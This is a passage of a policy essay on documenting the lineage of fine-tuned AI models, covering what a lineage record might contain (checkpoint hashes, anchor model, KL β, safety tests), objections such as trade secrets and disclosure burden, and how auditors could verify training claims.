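The documents that disclose the most about an anchor are ones that a fine-tuner can't see. An official with both the form's answers and a Model Report could know the parent, the main training stages, the safety measures and many test results. The developer of a small open model derived from the same parent might have only a model card, and few model cards name a dataset.

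### What a lineage record could contain

A useful record could be short. For each training stage, it would give the hashes of the starting checkpoint, the anchor and the resulting checkpoint, along with the training method, datasets, reward and β. It should also state how the developer computed the penalty and on which prompts, because two runs with the same β can restrain different behaviour. Finally, it would list the safety tests run on the resulting checkpoint and their results.

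Writing this down doesn't have to take much time. The training software already takes the anchor's location and β as inputs, so it could save them automatically. Describing the safety data and known failures would take more work, since somebody has to decide what counts as a failure and test for it.

Teichmann (2026) argues that whoever designs and trains a foundation model should bear the upstream duties of transparency and safety, on grounds that include control and foreseeability. This makes sense for pretraining and the first rounds of safety training, but it works less well for a long chain of modifications, because the original developer can't know what the third team did. Each team would need to document at least its own stage and pass on the records it received.

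### Objections

Trade secrets are the most serious obstacle to disclosure. A company may have spent heavily on its safety data and reward models, and competitors could use a detailed description to copy them. The EU lets authorities see more than customers can, but requires them to protect what they see. This protects the company well but leaves the fine-tuner without the information.

The objection is weaker for the anchor and β, because a competitor couldn't reproduce the data from the anchor's name and the value of β. Cho and colleagues published their β values, and Cursor explained its choice of KL estimator in a public report. A rule could require public disclosure of the parent model, the training stages, the anchor and β, and restrict access to the rewards and safety examples.

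Commercial pressure doesn't seem to rule out openness. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard of major AI developers, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, although some of the questions and companies had changed. These are overall scores, so a high one doesn't guarantee that a company has published the anchor for each stage.

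The burden of disclosure is a fair concern for individuals and small companies. The Code lets smaller signatories give less detail in their Model Reports, and the EU exempts most fine-tuners entirely. For lineage, it might be better to require a few exact facts from everyone and long explanations only from large developers. A hobbyist can state a parent model's hash and β in a minute, but can't run hundreds of safety tests.

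Disclosing a model's parent may also help attackers, because attacks can carry over from a parent to its descendants, and an attacker who knows the parent knows which model to practise on. Keeping the parent secret does little to protect models with public weights, since anyone can compare those weights with those of likely parents, but it gives closed models more protection.

Publishing a detailed list of successful attacks is riskier than publishing the name of a parent model. A developer could publish the kinds of request on which a model fails and give the exact prompts only to auditors and to developers who agree to keep them private. Fine-tuners would then know what to test without the public receiving working attacks.

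False statements are harder to deal with, since a dishonest developer can enter false information on any form. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a false report of β would seldom count as one. A signed attestation, in which a named person or company vouches for a lineage record, makes the signer accountable, but the record could still be false.

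An auditor could often expose a false claim about a model's parent independently by comparing weights, if later training had not been too heavy. Checking β requires much more access. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a suitable method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives the auditor the training data, the code and a series of saved checkpoints. The auditor repeats selected parts of the training and checks whether each leads to the next saved checkpoint.

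If a developer had reported β = 0.5 but used 0.04, repeating the training with the reported value should produce a model noticeably different from the developer's. The check might miss a change from 0.001 to zero, because ordinary differences between computers alter the result slightly. Passing the check would show only that the records match the training, so the auditor would still need to examine the data for backdoors or unwanted traits.

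Audits of this kind would require more staff than regulators now have. The AI Office's new enforcement team has 38 people (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Independent auditors could do some of the work. Outside evaluators of models with systemic risk already receive "relevant training data" where appropriate, but their task under the Code is to test the model's risks, not to verify its lineage.
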